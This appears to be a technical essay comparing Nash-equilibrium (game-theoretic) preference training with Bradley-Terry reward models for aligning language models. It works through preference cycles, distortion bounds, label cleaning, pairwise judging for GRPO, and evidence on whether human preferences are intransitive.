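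If three labelers each rank three responses at random, the chance that their majority votes form a cycle is 1/18. For the cycle in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, each result needs at least two votes, or six in total. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of these results, so each labeler must agree with exactly two, and each must disagree with a different one. Only three rankings agree with two of the results, and the labelers can hold one each in $3! = 6$ ways. The reverse cycle adds another six, so $12$ of the $6^3 = 216$ possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, and $12/216 = 1/18$.

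With $n$ responses, one can set aside $\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$ groups of three that don't overlap. Under uniformly random rankings, the order within one group is independent of the order within another, so

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$$

For $n = 64$, this lower bound is about 70%. The true figure is much higher, because the bound includes only 21 of the 41,664 possible groups of three. On average, about 2,300 of all the groups would be cyclic.

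Random rankings are a poor description of real annotators, who mostly agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

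This extension provides weaker support for Nash-based training than it seems to. Under the Luce model, a labeler puts $y_i$ above $y_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where $\lambda$ denotes the weights, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\log \lambda$. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labelers produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but the population has no cycle, and a scalar reward describes its preferences perfectly. The theorem's cycles result from sampling only a few labelers, so a preference model that reproduced them would be fitting noise. Cycles that persist however many people one asks require lasting differences in taste, as in the example of three people with three different rankings, and finding out how common those differences are requires data.

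A cycle among some responses doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give a case with four responses, where $y_4$ beats the others with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote while the other three form a cycle. The equilibrium always gives $y_4$. But $y_4$ also has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks it first too. The trained policy is therefore the same here, even though no reward can represent all the majorities. With three labelers and random rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks only at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of responses $n$ grows.

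Advocates of Nash training have a stronger argument when there is no cycle, because a fitted reward can still miss the Condorcet winner. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and the other three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. The Condorcet winner is $y_3$, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. If each pair is compared equally often, $y_1$ wins 70% of its comparisons and $y_3$ wins 60%, so the Bradley-Terry reward ranks $y_1$ first.

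Whether this counts as a failure depends on the developer's goal. Every labeler ranks $y_1$ first or second, while two of the five rank $y_3$ last. A developer who cares about majority contests will choose $y_3$, but one who wants an answer that few people dislike may well choose $y_1$.

### Expected reward and win rate

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the policy with the highest expected reward can lose to another policy when something restricts which responses it can give.

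Munos and colleagues construct a case with scores of 0 for $y_1$, $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ for $y_2$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for $y_3$. Suppose the policy can give $y_2$ only if it gives $y_1$ twice as often. A policy that gives $y_1$ two thirds of the time and $y_2$ one third has an expected reward of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.69 from always giving $y_3$. But $y_3$ beats $y_1$ with probability $2/3$ and $y_2$ with probability $2/11$, so against this mixture it wins

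$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505$$

The gap in this example is tiny, but it grows with more extreme scores. If $y_2$ scores 9 and $y_3$ scores 2, the mixture has an expected reward of 3, compared with 2 for always giving $y_3$, yet $y_3$ beats the mixture in about 59% of comparisons. This happens because a single response's score can raise the average reward without limit, while its win rate can't exceed 100%.

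If the scores measured how useful each answer is, a one-in-three chance of an outstanding answer could easily justify the risk, and the win rate would be the wrong thing to maximise. The advocates' best reply is that comparisons barely determine large scores. A gap of 7 predicts one upset in about 1,100 comparisons, and a gap of 9 predicts one in about 8,100. Few datasets could distinguish the two, so training a policy to maximise the larger score means relying on a number with little evidence behind it.

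It is unclear how often this matters for a language model. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can act as a soft version of the restriction in their example, and a network that shares its parameters across prompts is presumably restricted in other ways. Either way, the argument supports an objective with an upper limit, which doesn't require an equilibrium. A developer could maximise the win rate against a fixed opponent, as IPO does on a fixed dataset.

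### Dependence on which responses annotators see

A reward model learns each response's score from comparisons with other responses in the dataset. Munos and colleagues prove that, at the best Bradley-Terry fit, each response's predicted average win rate against the dataset's responses equals its actual one. The reward therefore ranks responses by how well they do against the dataset's particular mix of responses. The mix makes no difference if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but otherwise some other mix of the same responses would give different score gaps.

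The five labelers illustrate this. Suppose $y_2$ makes up a share $q$ of the responses in the dataset, $y_1$ and $y_3$ split the rest equally, and each comparison pairs two independent draws. The fitted reward is highest for $y_1$ if $q$ is above 20% and for $y_3$ if it is below. So the frequency of $y_2$ in the data determines which of the other two the policy will give, even though nobody ranks $y_2$ first. A preference model learns about each pair separately, so with enough data it learns that $y_3$ beats $y_1$ 60% of the time, whatever the value of $q$.

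The practical benefit would come when a developer alternates between training the policy and collecting new comparisons. Munos and colleagues argue that the developer has to retrain the reward model each time, because the policy's responses have changed, but can keep the preference model and update it with the new data.

They also acknowledge that the independence is exact only with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. A real preference model is more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen often, so it too depends on the dataset. They expect it to depend much less than a reward model does, but they did not measure this. The difference may not be large. For 64 responses, a reward model needs 64 scores, while a preference model has to cover 2,016 pairs. If two responses each make up 1% of the samples, they are compared with each other in only about two of every 10,000 comparisons,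 so the preference model has to generalise from other pairs and may do so incorrectly. Training also moves the policy towards responses that are rare or absent in the original dataset. Munos and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty in their game, since the preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy.

The objection applies most clearly to a reward model that a developer fits only once, and less to iterative DPO, which refits its scores each round.

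### Serving a divided population

Like Munos and colleagues, Liu and colleagues value the equilibrium because it mixes several responses, which they describe as a way to preserve minority preferences without a KL penalty.

The theorems of Liu and colleagues show how narrow this protection is. With no ties, the unpenalised equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and then it uses at least three. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium always gives that answer, as the reward maximiser does, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. The policy becomes diverse only when majority preferences form a cycle, and people can disagree without creating one.

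Even within a cycle, the equilibrium can give some responses no weight. Liu and colleagues describe a cycle of four responses. The equilibrium policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the three.

Similarly, the equilibrium does not always shift smoothly. In Munos and colleagues' example, the weights change gradually with group sizes because the same cycle persists throughout. With two responses there is no cycle, and the unpenalised equilibrium jumps from one to the other as support passes 50%.

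A KL penalty removes that jump in both approaches. For two responses and an even reference policy, the penalised equilibrium gives the first response log-odds of $(p - 1/2)/\tau$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. Ordinary RLHF with an exact Bradley-Terry reward gives it log-odds of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.6$ and penalties of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, both policies choose the first response about 73% of the time. A developer who mainly wants some variety in the answers can therefore get it from ordinary RLHF by adjusting the penalty, at least when opinion divides between two options. Another objection, which applies to any mixed policy, is that a user receives a random draw from the mixture, which may not be the answer that suits them.

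### Average user utility

The strongest theoretical argument is about users' average satisfaction. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. Under their Bradley-Terry model, a user with utilities $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$. The constant $s$ is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. Users' utilities can differ in any way, and the developer sees only their pooled comparisons.

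A training method's distortion compares the policy it produces with the policy that has the highest average utility within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. It is the best policy's average utility divided by that of the policy produced, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method might deliver only half the achievable utility. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the number of comparisons goes to infinity and that training reaches the exact optimum.

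Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds, where $D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | Cannot guarantee better than $D(s)$ | Cannot guarantee better than $D(s)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(s)$ | $D(s)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $s$ when $s$ is large; at most $D(s)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |

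If people choose a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 only 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $D(s)$ is 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. Without a KL limit, the corresponding upper bound for RLHF is about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 19% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while 81% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. With $s = 4.6$, every pair of responses splits almost exactly 50:50 in the pooled data. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but no method can identify it from one comparison per person. The problem nearly disappears when choices are noisier, because people with a weak preference then choose less consistently than people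 with a strong one. At $s = 1$, the bound is only 1.08.

The proof for Nash learning uses the defining property of the equilibrium directly. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of a policy, and let $\pi^\dagger$ be the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including $\pi^\dagger$. For utilities between 0 and 1, the logistic function lies below a linear expression:

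$$\sigma\big(s(u - v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; s\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(s) - 1/2}{s}$$

Averaging over users and responses gives $0 \le \frac{1}{4}U(\pi^*) - \ell\, U(\pi^\dagger)$, so the ratio $U(\pi^\dagger)/U(\pi^*)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(s)$. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer chose the pairs to compare, so the bound holds for any dataset that covers every response.

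RLHF has no such protection. A small case, built on the same plan as the proof by Gölz and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. Take $s = 4.6$ and these utilities:

| Users | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the reference policy almost never gives $y_3$ and the KL limit keeps it rare, so the choice is between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The average utility is 0.21 for $y_1$ and 0.04 for $y_2$, and users prefer $y_1$ in about 70% of direct comparisons. Against $y_3$, however, $y_2$ wins 4.9% of comparisons and $y_1$ wins 4.6%, because a few users like $y_2$ a lot. If nearly all the data consist of comparisons with $y_3$, the fitted reward ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$, and RLHF delivers about a fifth of the achievable utility. Nash learning uses the direct comparison and chooses $y_1$.

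This example contains no preference cycle, so the argument holds even if cycles are rare. Its weakness is that the reward ranks $y_2$ first only if $y_3$ makes up more than 98% of the responses that annotators compare, although the model being trained hardly ever writes $y_3$. Developers often collect comparisons on responses from the model itself or a closely related one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Their only lower bound for that case is the much milder one without a KL limit. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. That condition is closer to practice when developers select pairs deliberately, but the result is also a worst case.

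The guarantee for Nash learning also weakens with limited data. Its error term depends on how often the rarest response appears in the comparisons, and halving that frequency roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy. Because a language model has a vast number of possible responses, the bound is at best a reason to expect Nash learning to fail less severely than reward-model RLHF, and it does not predict how much more users will like the trained model.

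A policy can also have high average utility while serving one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the Nash guarantee covers the whole population, not each subgroup. Suppose half the users value only one answer and half value only another. Any single mixture of the two answers gives an average utility of one half, but a policy that depends on the user's group can achieve 1. Their algorithm learns such a policy from known group memberships, which may overlap. Its distortion bound approaches $D(s)$ for every group at once as data accumulate.

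Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than training a language model, but the result suggests that knowing something about the user can help more than finding the best single mixture for everyone.

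## The case for a scalar reward, and for pairwise judging without an equilibrium

Most of the failures that advocates of Nash training describe come from fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to preferences it doesn't match. Some critics would keep the scalar reward but require less of it. Others agree that comparing responses directly gives better information than scoring them separately, but see no need to solve a game with the results.

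### A reward only has to rank responses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people prefer one response to another. It only needs to put responses in the right order. If $r$ is the true utility and $\hat r$ the learned reward, they ask for order consistency, which means that for any two responses

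$$\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) > 0$$

Any strictly increasing transformation of the true utility meets this condition, so the Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to learn an order. Sun and colleagues instead train an ordinary binary classifier on single responses labelled as winners or losers, and use its logit as the score.

Nobody can observe the true utility, so in practice the objective is the share of annotators' choices that agree with the reward's ranking. Using this objective addresses two of the complaints against scalar rewards. If majority preferences contain no cycle, the majority ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, so no other ranking can agree with more choices, however often each pair appears in the data.

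In the earlier example, two of the five labelers rank the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. If each pair is compared equally often, the order $y_3, y_1, y_2$ agrees with 73% of choices and the Bradley-Terry order $y_1, y_3, y_2$ with 67%. A reward trained purely for pairwise accuracy would therefore put the Condorcet winner, $y_3$, first, whatever the mix of responses in the dataset.

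Accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so developers train on smooth substitutes that lose this property. The Bradley-Terry loss and the classifier both put $y_1$ first here, because both rank responses by how often they win against the rest of the dataset.

The formal guarantee is also weak. With one choice of constants, the theorem of Sun and colleagues assumes that the learned order agrees with 99.5% of annotations and that annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. Even then, it guarantees the correct order for a little under 70% of pairs. In their own illustrations of annotation noise, only 67% to 84% of labels are correct.

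Sun and colleagues also claim that an increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change the result of optimisation. That is true for best-of-n selection, where a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for the RLHF objective, whose optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 5. But with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that is uniform over the three responses, the optimal policy gives the top response 67% of the time when its score is 2 and 98% of the time when its score is 5.

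The main reply from defenders of Nash methods is that order consistency assumes the very point in dispute, that each response has a single true utility and disagreement among annotators is noise around it. If the pooled preferences contain a lasting cycle, there is no true order to recover.

A scalar reward still has a practical advantage when data are sparse. Sun and colleagues point out that each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. A model that assumes a single scale can then be wrong in far fewer ways, if the scale is roughly right.

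### Correcting the labels instead of changing the model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept that preference data contain cycles but still use the Bradley-Terry model, which they call a "smooth surrogate" for a noisy, partly cyclic set of preferences. They think cycles arise mostly from near ties, subjective questions and groups of annotators who disagree, so they work on improving the labels.

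The researchers began with 40 million public preference pairs. In the first stage, language models tagged pairs by task, objectivity and controversy. About three quarters of the pairs were objective, and a similar share had low controversy. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, tested it on human-verified labels, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. LLM judges labelled these new pairs after being shown similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

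The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. Pairs could stay unchanged if the first-stage model agreed with their labels, and LLM judges re-evaluated the rest. A further filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with the gold model and with either the first-stage model or the judges. This process left 26 million pairs. An experimental version also used discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped.

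Suppose A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, while the gold model scores A above B and B above C. The filter will then reject the third label, and swapping it removes the cycle. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe contradictory labels as "corrected or down-weighted", though in their procedure down-weighting amounts to leaving a pair out.

People who checked samples of the result agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an experiment on the first stage alone, the average after eight rounds was 72.2 with the original labels, 74.2 after models filtered the labels without human guidance, and 83.0 with the full procedure. Better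 labels greatly improved the scores without any change to the loss.

These results provide much less evidence about cycles. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't count cycles before and after the cleaning, or train a preference model on the same data for comparison. The gold model also gives scalar scores, so it must disagree with at least one label in any cycle, whether the cycle comes from a careless annotator or from real differences in taste. A developer probably wants this for factual questions. The Nash side's objection is stronger for the quarter of pairs that are subjective. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences, and that their fixed annotation guidelines may miss minority views. They also note that a model that represents cycles could be trained on the cleaned data.

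### Adding a unit test to a preference

A scalar reward is easy to combine with other training signals. For a coding prompt, a developer might use

$$R(y) = r(y) + w\,t(y) - c\,\ell(y)$$

where $t(y)$ is 1 if the code passes its unit tests and 0 otherwise, $\ell(y)$ is the response's length, and $w$ and $c$ are weights. A safety penalty is one more term. Every term describes a single response, so PPO or GRPO can use the sum directly. The same number can also filter training data or select the best of n answers when the model is in use.

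Order consistency is no longer enough here, because the size of the gaps between scores matters. Bradley-Terry scores are measured in log-odds, so $w = 2$ means that passing the tests makes up for an answer that people would otherwise reject 88% of the time. An increasing transformation of $r$ changes that trade-off. Filtering has a similar problem, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't fix a common zero point across prompts, and so don't justify using one cut-off score for all of them. Sun and colleagues propose collecting comparisons across prompts, mainly to improve label quality, and these would also help with the cut-off.

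In game-theoretic training, the preference model describes two responses and the test describes one. To combine them, the developer can take the difference between the two test results:

$$A(y, y') = \mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + w\big(t(y) - t(y')\big)$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $A$, so the game remains symmetric, and its equilibrium at least ties with every opponent on the combined payoff. Suppose that 90% of the time, people prefer a clearly explained answer that fails the tests to a terse one that passes. The passing answer's payoff is $0.1 - 0.5 + w$, so it wins if $w$ is above 0.4. If $w$ is above 0.5, a passing answer beats a failing one whatever people think of the writing. No fixed weight can guarantee this if the test result is added to an unbounded reward instead.

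The changes to the training algorithms are small:

- Nash-MD uses $A(y,y')$ as its reward in place of $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - 1/2$.
- SPPO adds $w$ times the difference between the response's test result and the average result in the sample to its estimated win rate.
- INPO changes its target gap from $\eta/2$ to $\eta/2 + \eta w\big(t(y_c) - t(y_r)\big)$, which can be negative if the preferred response fails and the other passes.

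Combining rewards is therefore a weaker argument against Nash training than it first appears. The convenience of a scalar matters more outside training. Best-of-n selection with a preference model, for example, requires comparing the candidates with each other or with a reference answer, because the model can't score an answer on its own. When rewards are combined, the equilibrium's guarantee also applies to the combined payoff, so another policy may still win more than half the time on human preference alone.

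### Comparing in pairs, then giving each response a score

A judge that scores answers one at a time may give several good answers the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, or nearly the same score, in which case GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation and magnifies differences that are mostly noise. Comparing two answers side by side may show which is better. *ArenaRL* (2026) makes this case for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its judge compares two attempts at a task and scores each one. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on *ArenaRL* and names "discrimination collapse" as the problem that relative ranking should solve.

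Evidence is mixed on whether pairwise judging is better than scoring each response separately. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that separate scoring has been more effective in other work. They chose pairwise labels because they couldn't hold human annotators and several language models to the same scoring standard.

A developer has to turn pairwise verdicts into one number per response before an ordinary algorithm can use them. Suppose a policy writes four answers, A to D, and a judge compares all six pairs. In the first case, each answer beats every later one. In the second, the verdicts are the same except that D beats A. This creates a cycle, since A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A.

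| Answer | Wins, no cycle | GRPO advantage | Wins, with the cycle | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.34 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 1 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.00 |

Dividing wins by three gives the win rate, which *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses as the reward in one of its baselines. Net wins (wins minus losses) give the same advantages when there are no ties, because GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale. With the cycle, A receives the same advantage as B although the judge preferred A, and C receives the same advantage as D although the judge preferred C.

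Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. If the developer updates them after each comparison, they also depend on the order of the comparisons. For example, if three answers start at 1000 with the common step size of 32, and A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, the ratings end at 998.5 for A, 1000.7 for B and 1000.8 for C. Each answer has one win and one loss, so the win rate gives no training signal. If the three answers were the whole group, GRPO would turn the Elo ratings into advantages of −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72, purely because of the comparison order.

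*ArenaFlow* instead runs a seeded knockout tournament and gives each attempt a reward of $1 - \text{rank}/(N-1)$, where the best of the $N$ attempts has rank 0. With four attempts, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For the cycle in the table, B wins an unseeded knockout if A meets D in the first round, and A wins otherwise.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most cycles in an LLM judge's verdicts to random error, and object that win rates produce uninformative ties. Their method uses a fast approximation to look for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycle, then scores each answer by its wins minus losses in the remaining verdicts. In the table, removing D's win over A gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. When three answers form a cycle by themselves, removing any one of the three verdicts breaks it, so the resulting order is arbitrary.

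Using win rates in this way is similar to Nash training. An answer's win rate within its group estimates the same quantity as in SPPO, so a developer who samples new answers at each step and reinforces those with high win rates is training by self-play. Advocates of Nash training can object that this developer uses the same game but omits the parts of the method that make training converge. That objection is fair for a long run with no KL penalty, but the two sides disagree fairly little about a short run with one.

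### What the equilibrium can and cannot deliver

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses games whose payoff is a function $\Psi$ of the preference probability. Part of the analysis favours game-theoretic training. Where a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium selects it if and only if $\Psi(p) \geq \Psi(1/2)$ for every probability $p > 1/2$ and $\Psi(p) < \Psi(1/2)$ for every $p < 1/2$. An overconfident preference model that turns every 55% majority into 90% therefore still leads to the Condorcet winner.

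Without a Condorcet winner, the natural requirement is to stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Shi and colleagues call a method Smith consistent if its equilibria use only those responses. For a $\Psi$ that is continuous at one half, this also requires

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(1/2)$$

The ordinary win rate satisfies this condition if the probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models don't guarantee this, including those of Munos and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. With such a model, the equilibrium may give weight to responses that lose to every member of the Smith set. Averaging the verdicts from both orders would fix this but would double the number of comparisons.

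The log-odds payoff $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$ is also Smith consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this payoff equals $r(y) - r(y')$, so each player maximises expected reward. Reward-model RLHF then already solves the game, and a separate search for an equilibrium adds nothing.

Preference matching is a stricter standard of diversity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it requires a policy proportional to $\exp(r(y))$, so if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the policy gives that answer 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that the unpenalised game can't achieve this in general, assuming that the payoff for a pair of responses depends smoothly on the ratio of their target probabilities and not on the number of possible responses. No such payoff makes every target policy the unique equilibrium.

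Xiao and colleagues showed earlier that RLHF can match preferences with a modified penalty. In the simplest case, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy are enough. The impossibility result doesn't cover the game with KL penalties, which can come close to matching preferences. With two answers, a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 0.25$, the policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when preferences split 60:40, and 83% of the time when they split 90:10.

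It isn't obvious that an assistant should give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 70% of people want one answer and 30% another, a policy that always gives the first satisfies 70% of them. A policy that randomises in the same proportions satisfies $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, because the draw is independent of who is asking. In an even three-way cycle, randomising doesn't change the share of people who get their favourite, though the same people no longer miss out every time.

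In game theory, randomising protects a player from an opponent who could exploit predictable choices. A rival developer might exploit a predictable model on a leaderboard, but a user asking for advice is not trying to beat the assistant's answer. Variety is useful when someone wants story ideas or several drafts, but a user with a medical or legal question should not get conflicting advice on different days. When users disagree about which answer is best, asking them what matters to them or setting out the options in one answer would usually serve them better than choosing an answer at random.

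## How often preferences form cycles

Much of the case for Nash-based training depends on real preferences forming cycles. Cycles in a dataset don't by themselves show that the underlying preferences are cyclic, because labeling mistakes also produce cycles. The measured rate of cycles has to be compared with the rate that mistakes alone would produce.

### What noise alone produces

Suppose the true order is A, then B, then C, and an annotator gets each of the three comparisons wrong independently with probability $e$. The verdicts can form a cycle in two ways. If the annotator gets only A against C wrong, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This happens with probability $e(1-e)^2$. If the annotator gets A against C right and the other two wrong, the cycle runs in the opposite direction, with probability $e^2(1-e)$. Together,

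$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 10% therefore makes 9% of triples look cyclic, and flipping a coin for every comparison makes 25% look cyclic.

Two annotators with error rate $e$ disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is twice the expected share of cyclic triples. If two experts agree 80% of the time and every disagreement is a mistake, we should expect 10% of triples to look cyclic.

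The formula is only a rough guide, because people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. In a Bradley-Terry model where A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 84% of the time. The average error rate is then 25%. At that rate, the formula gives 19% cyclic triples, but the exact figure under the model is 15%.

Position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, can have a much larger effect. If a judge always picks the response it sees first, every triple is cyclic when the experimenter shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. No triple is cyclic when the order is always alphabetical, and 25% are when the orders are random, the same rate as for coin flips.

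### Individual people

Psychologists have argued about cyclic preferences for decades. In an influential 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky used five gambles and showed each participant all ten pairs 20 times, with decoys in between. People often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so Tversky counted one gamble as preferred if the participant chose it most of the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses $x$ over $y$ at least half the time, and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time, also chooses $x$ over $z$ at least half the time.

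Tversky reported violations of transitivity, but later researchers disputed that they showed cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain one problem with a story about a student who lets his advisor choose where to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her choices look cyclic, but she teaches in three different buildings and picks the place closest to where she is teaching that day. From each building, she has a consistent ranking of the three places.

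They therefore propose a different test, which allows a person's ranking to change from one occasion to the next. Any ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ must put $x$ above $z$. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, it follows that

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

The advisor's choices satisfy this triangle inequality, since $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$. Another advisor in the story chooses $x$ over $y$ 90% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 90% of the time and $x$ over $z$ only 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, since $0.9 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 1.1$ is greater than 1, so no mixture of consistent rankings can produce them.

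Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations of the triangle inequalities occurred about 5% of the time, the rate expected from a statistical test's false alarms alone. They concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals, even though researchers had designed some experiments to provoke intransitive choices.

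That conclusion gives only limited support to scalar rewards. The first advisor is consistent on any given day, but no scalar reward can match all three of her majority choices, just as with three people who hold three different rankings. For reward modelling, the relevant condition is that the pooled choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, regardless of what causes a violation.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023), from the University of Zurich, provides stronger evidence that some individuals have cyclic preferences. Choice frequencies alone can mislead, because someone whose choices contain lopsided noise may choose the less preferred option more than half the time. The paper's method therefore also uses response times. People tend to choose faster and more consistently when they clearly prefer one option, so the speed of a choice is evidence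 of how strong the preference is.

For some pairs of options, choice frequencies and response times together reveal which one a person prefers, whatever form the noise takes. If those revealed preferences form a cycle, transitive preferences plus noise cannot explain it. The researchers applied the method to two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. Among the cycles for which the method revealed preferences, 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other were non-transitive. These percentages are shares of those cycles, not of all triples of lotteries.

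The most frequent violations involved a series of small trade-offs. A participant would repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize and end up back at the first lottery. Something similar could happen with written answers if a reader preferred each small simplification of a text but also preferred the full original to the final version. The experiments covered only lotteries, and the method assumes that response times fall as preferences get stronger.

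### Pooled human preferences

Developers usually train on the pooled choices of many people. Suppose these choices form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An annotator whose own preferences are consistent can agree with at most two of these three majorities, so if every annotator is consistent, the majorities can't average more than two thirds. For example, if 80% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, at most 50% can prefer C to A, which is not a majority. Consistent annotators can therefore produce a cycle only if a substantial minority disagrees with at least one of the majorities.

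Measuring these cycles requires votes on all three pairs in a triple of responses to the same prompt, and enough votes on each pair to identify the majority. Ordinary preference datasets lack one or both:

- A typical training set has each response in only one comparison, so it contains no complete triples.
- The human-labelled part of AlpacaEval has four annotations per question, by the account of Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, but only two responses to each of its roughly 650 questions. Two responses can't form a cycle.
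- MT-Bench's human judgments cover six models' answers to 80 questions, which makes 1,200 possible pairs. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, put the first-turn data at 1,689 items, or about 1.4 per pair.

A count of cycles in the MT-Bench data would rest largely on single verdicts, which can be quite noisy. Yu and colleagues cite 65.7% agreement between human annotators on AlpacaEval. If that is the chance that two annotators agree, and all disagreement is error, about 17% of triples would look cyclic in single-vote data even if there were no real cycles. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, which could produce real cycles, but an agreement rate can't show how much.

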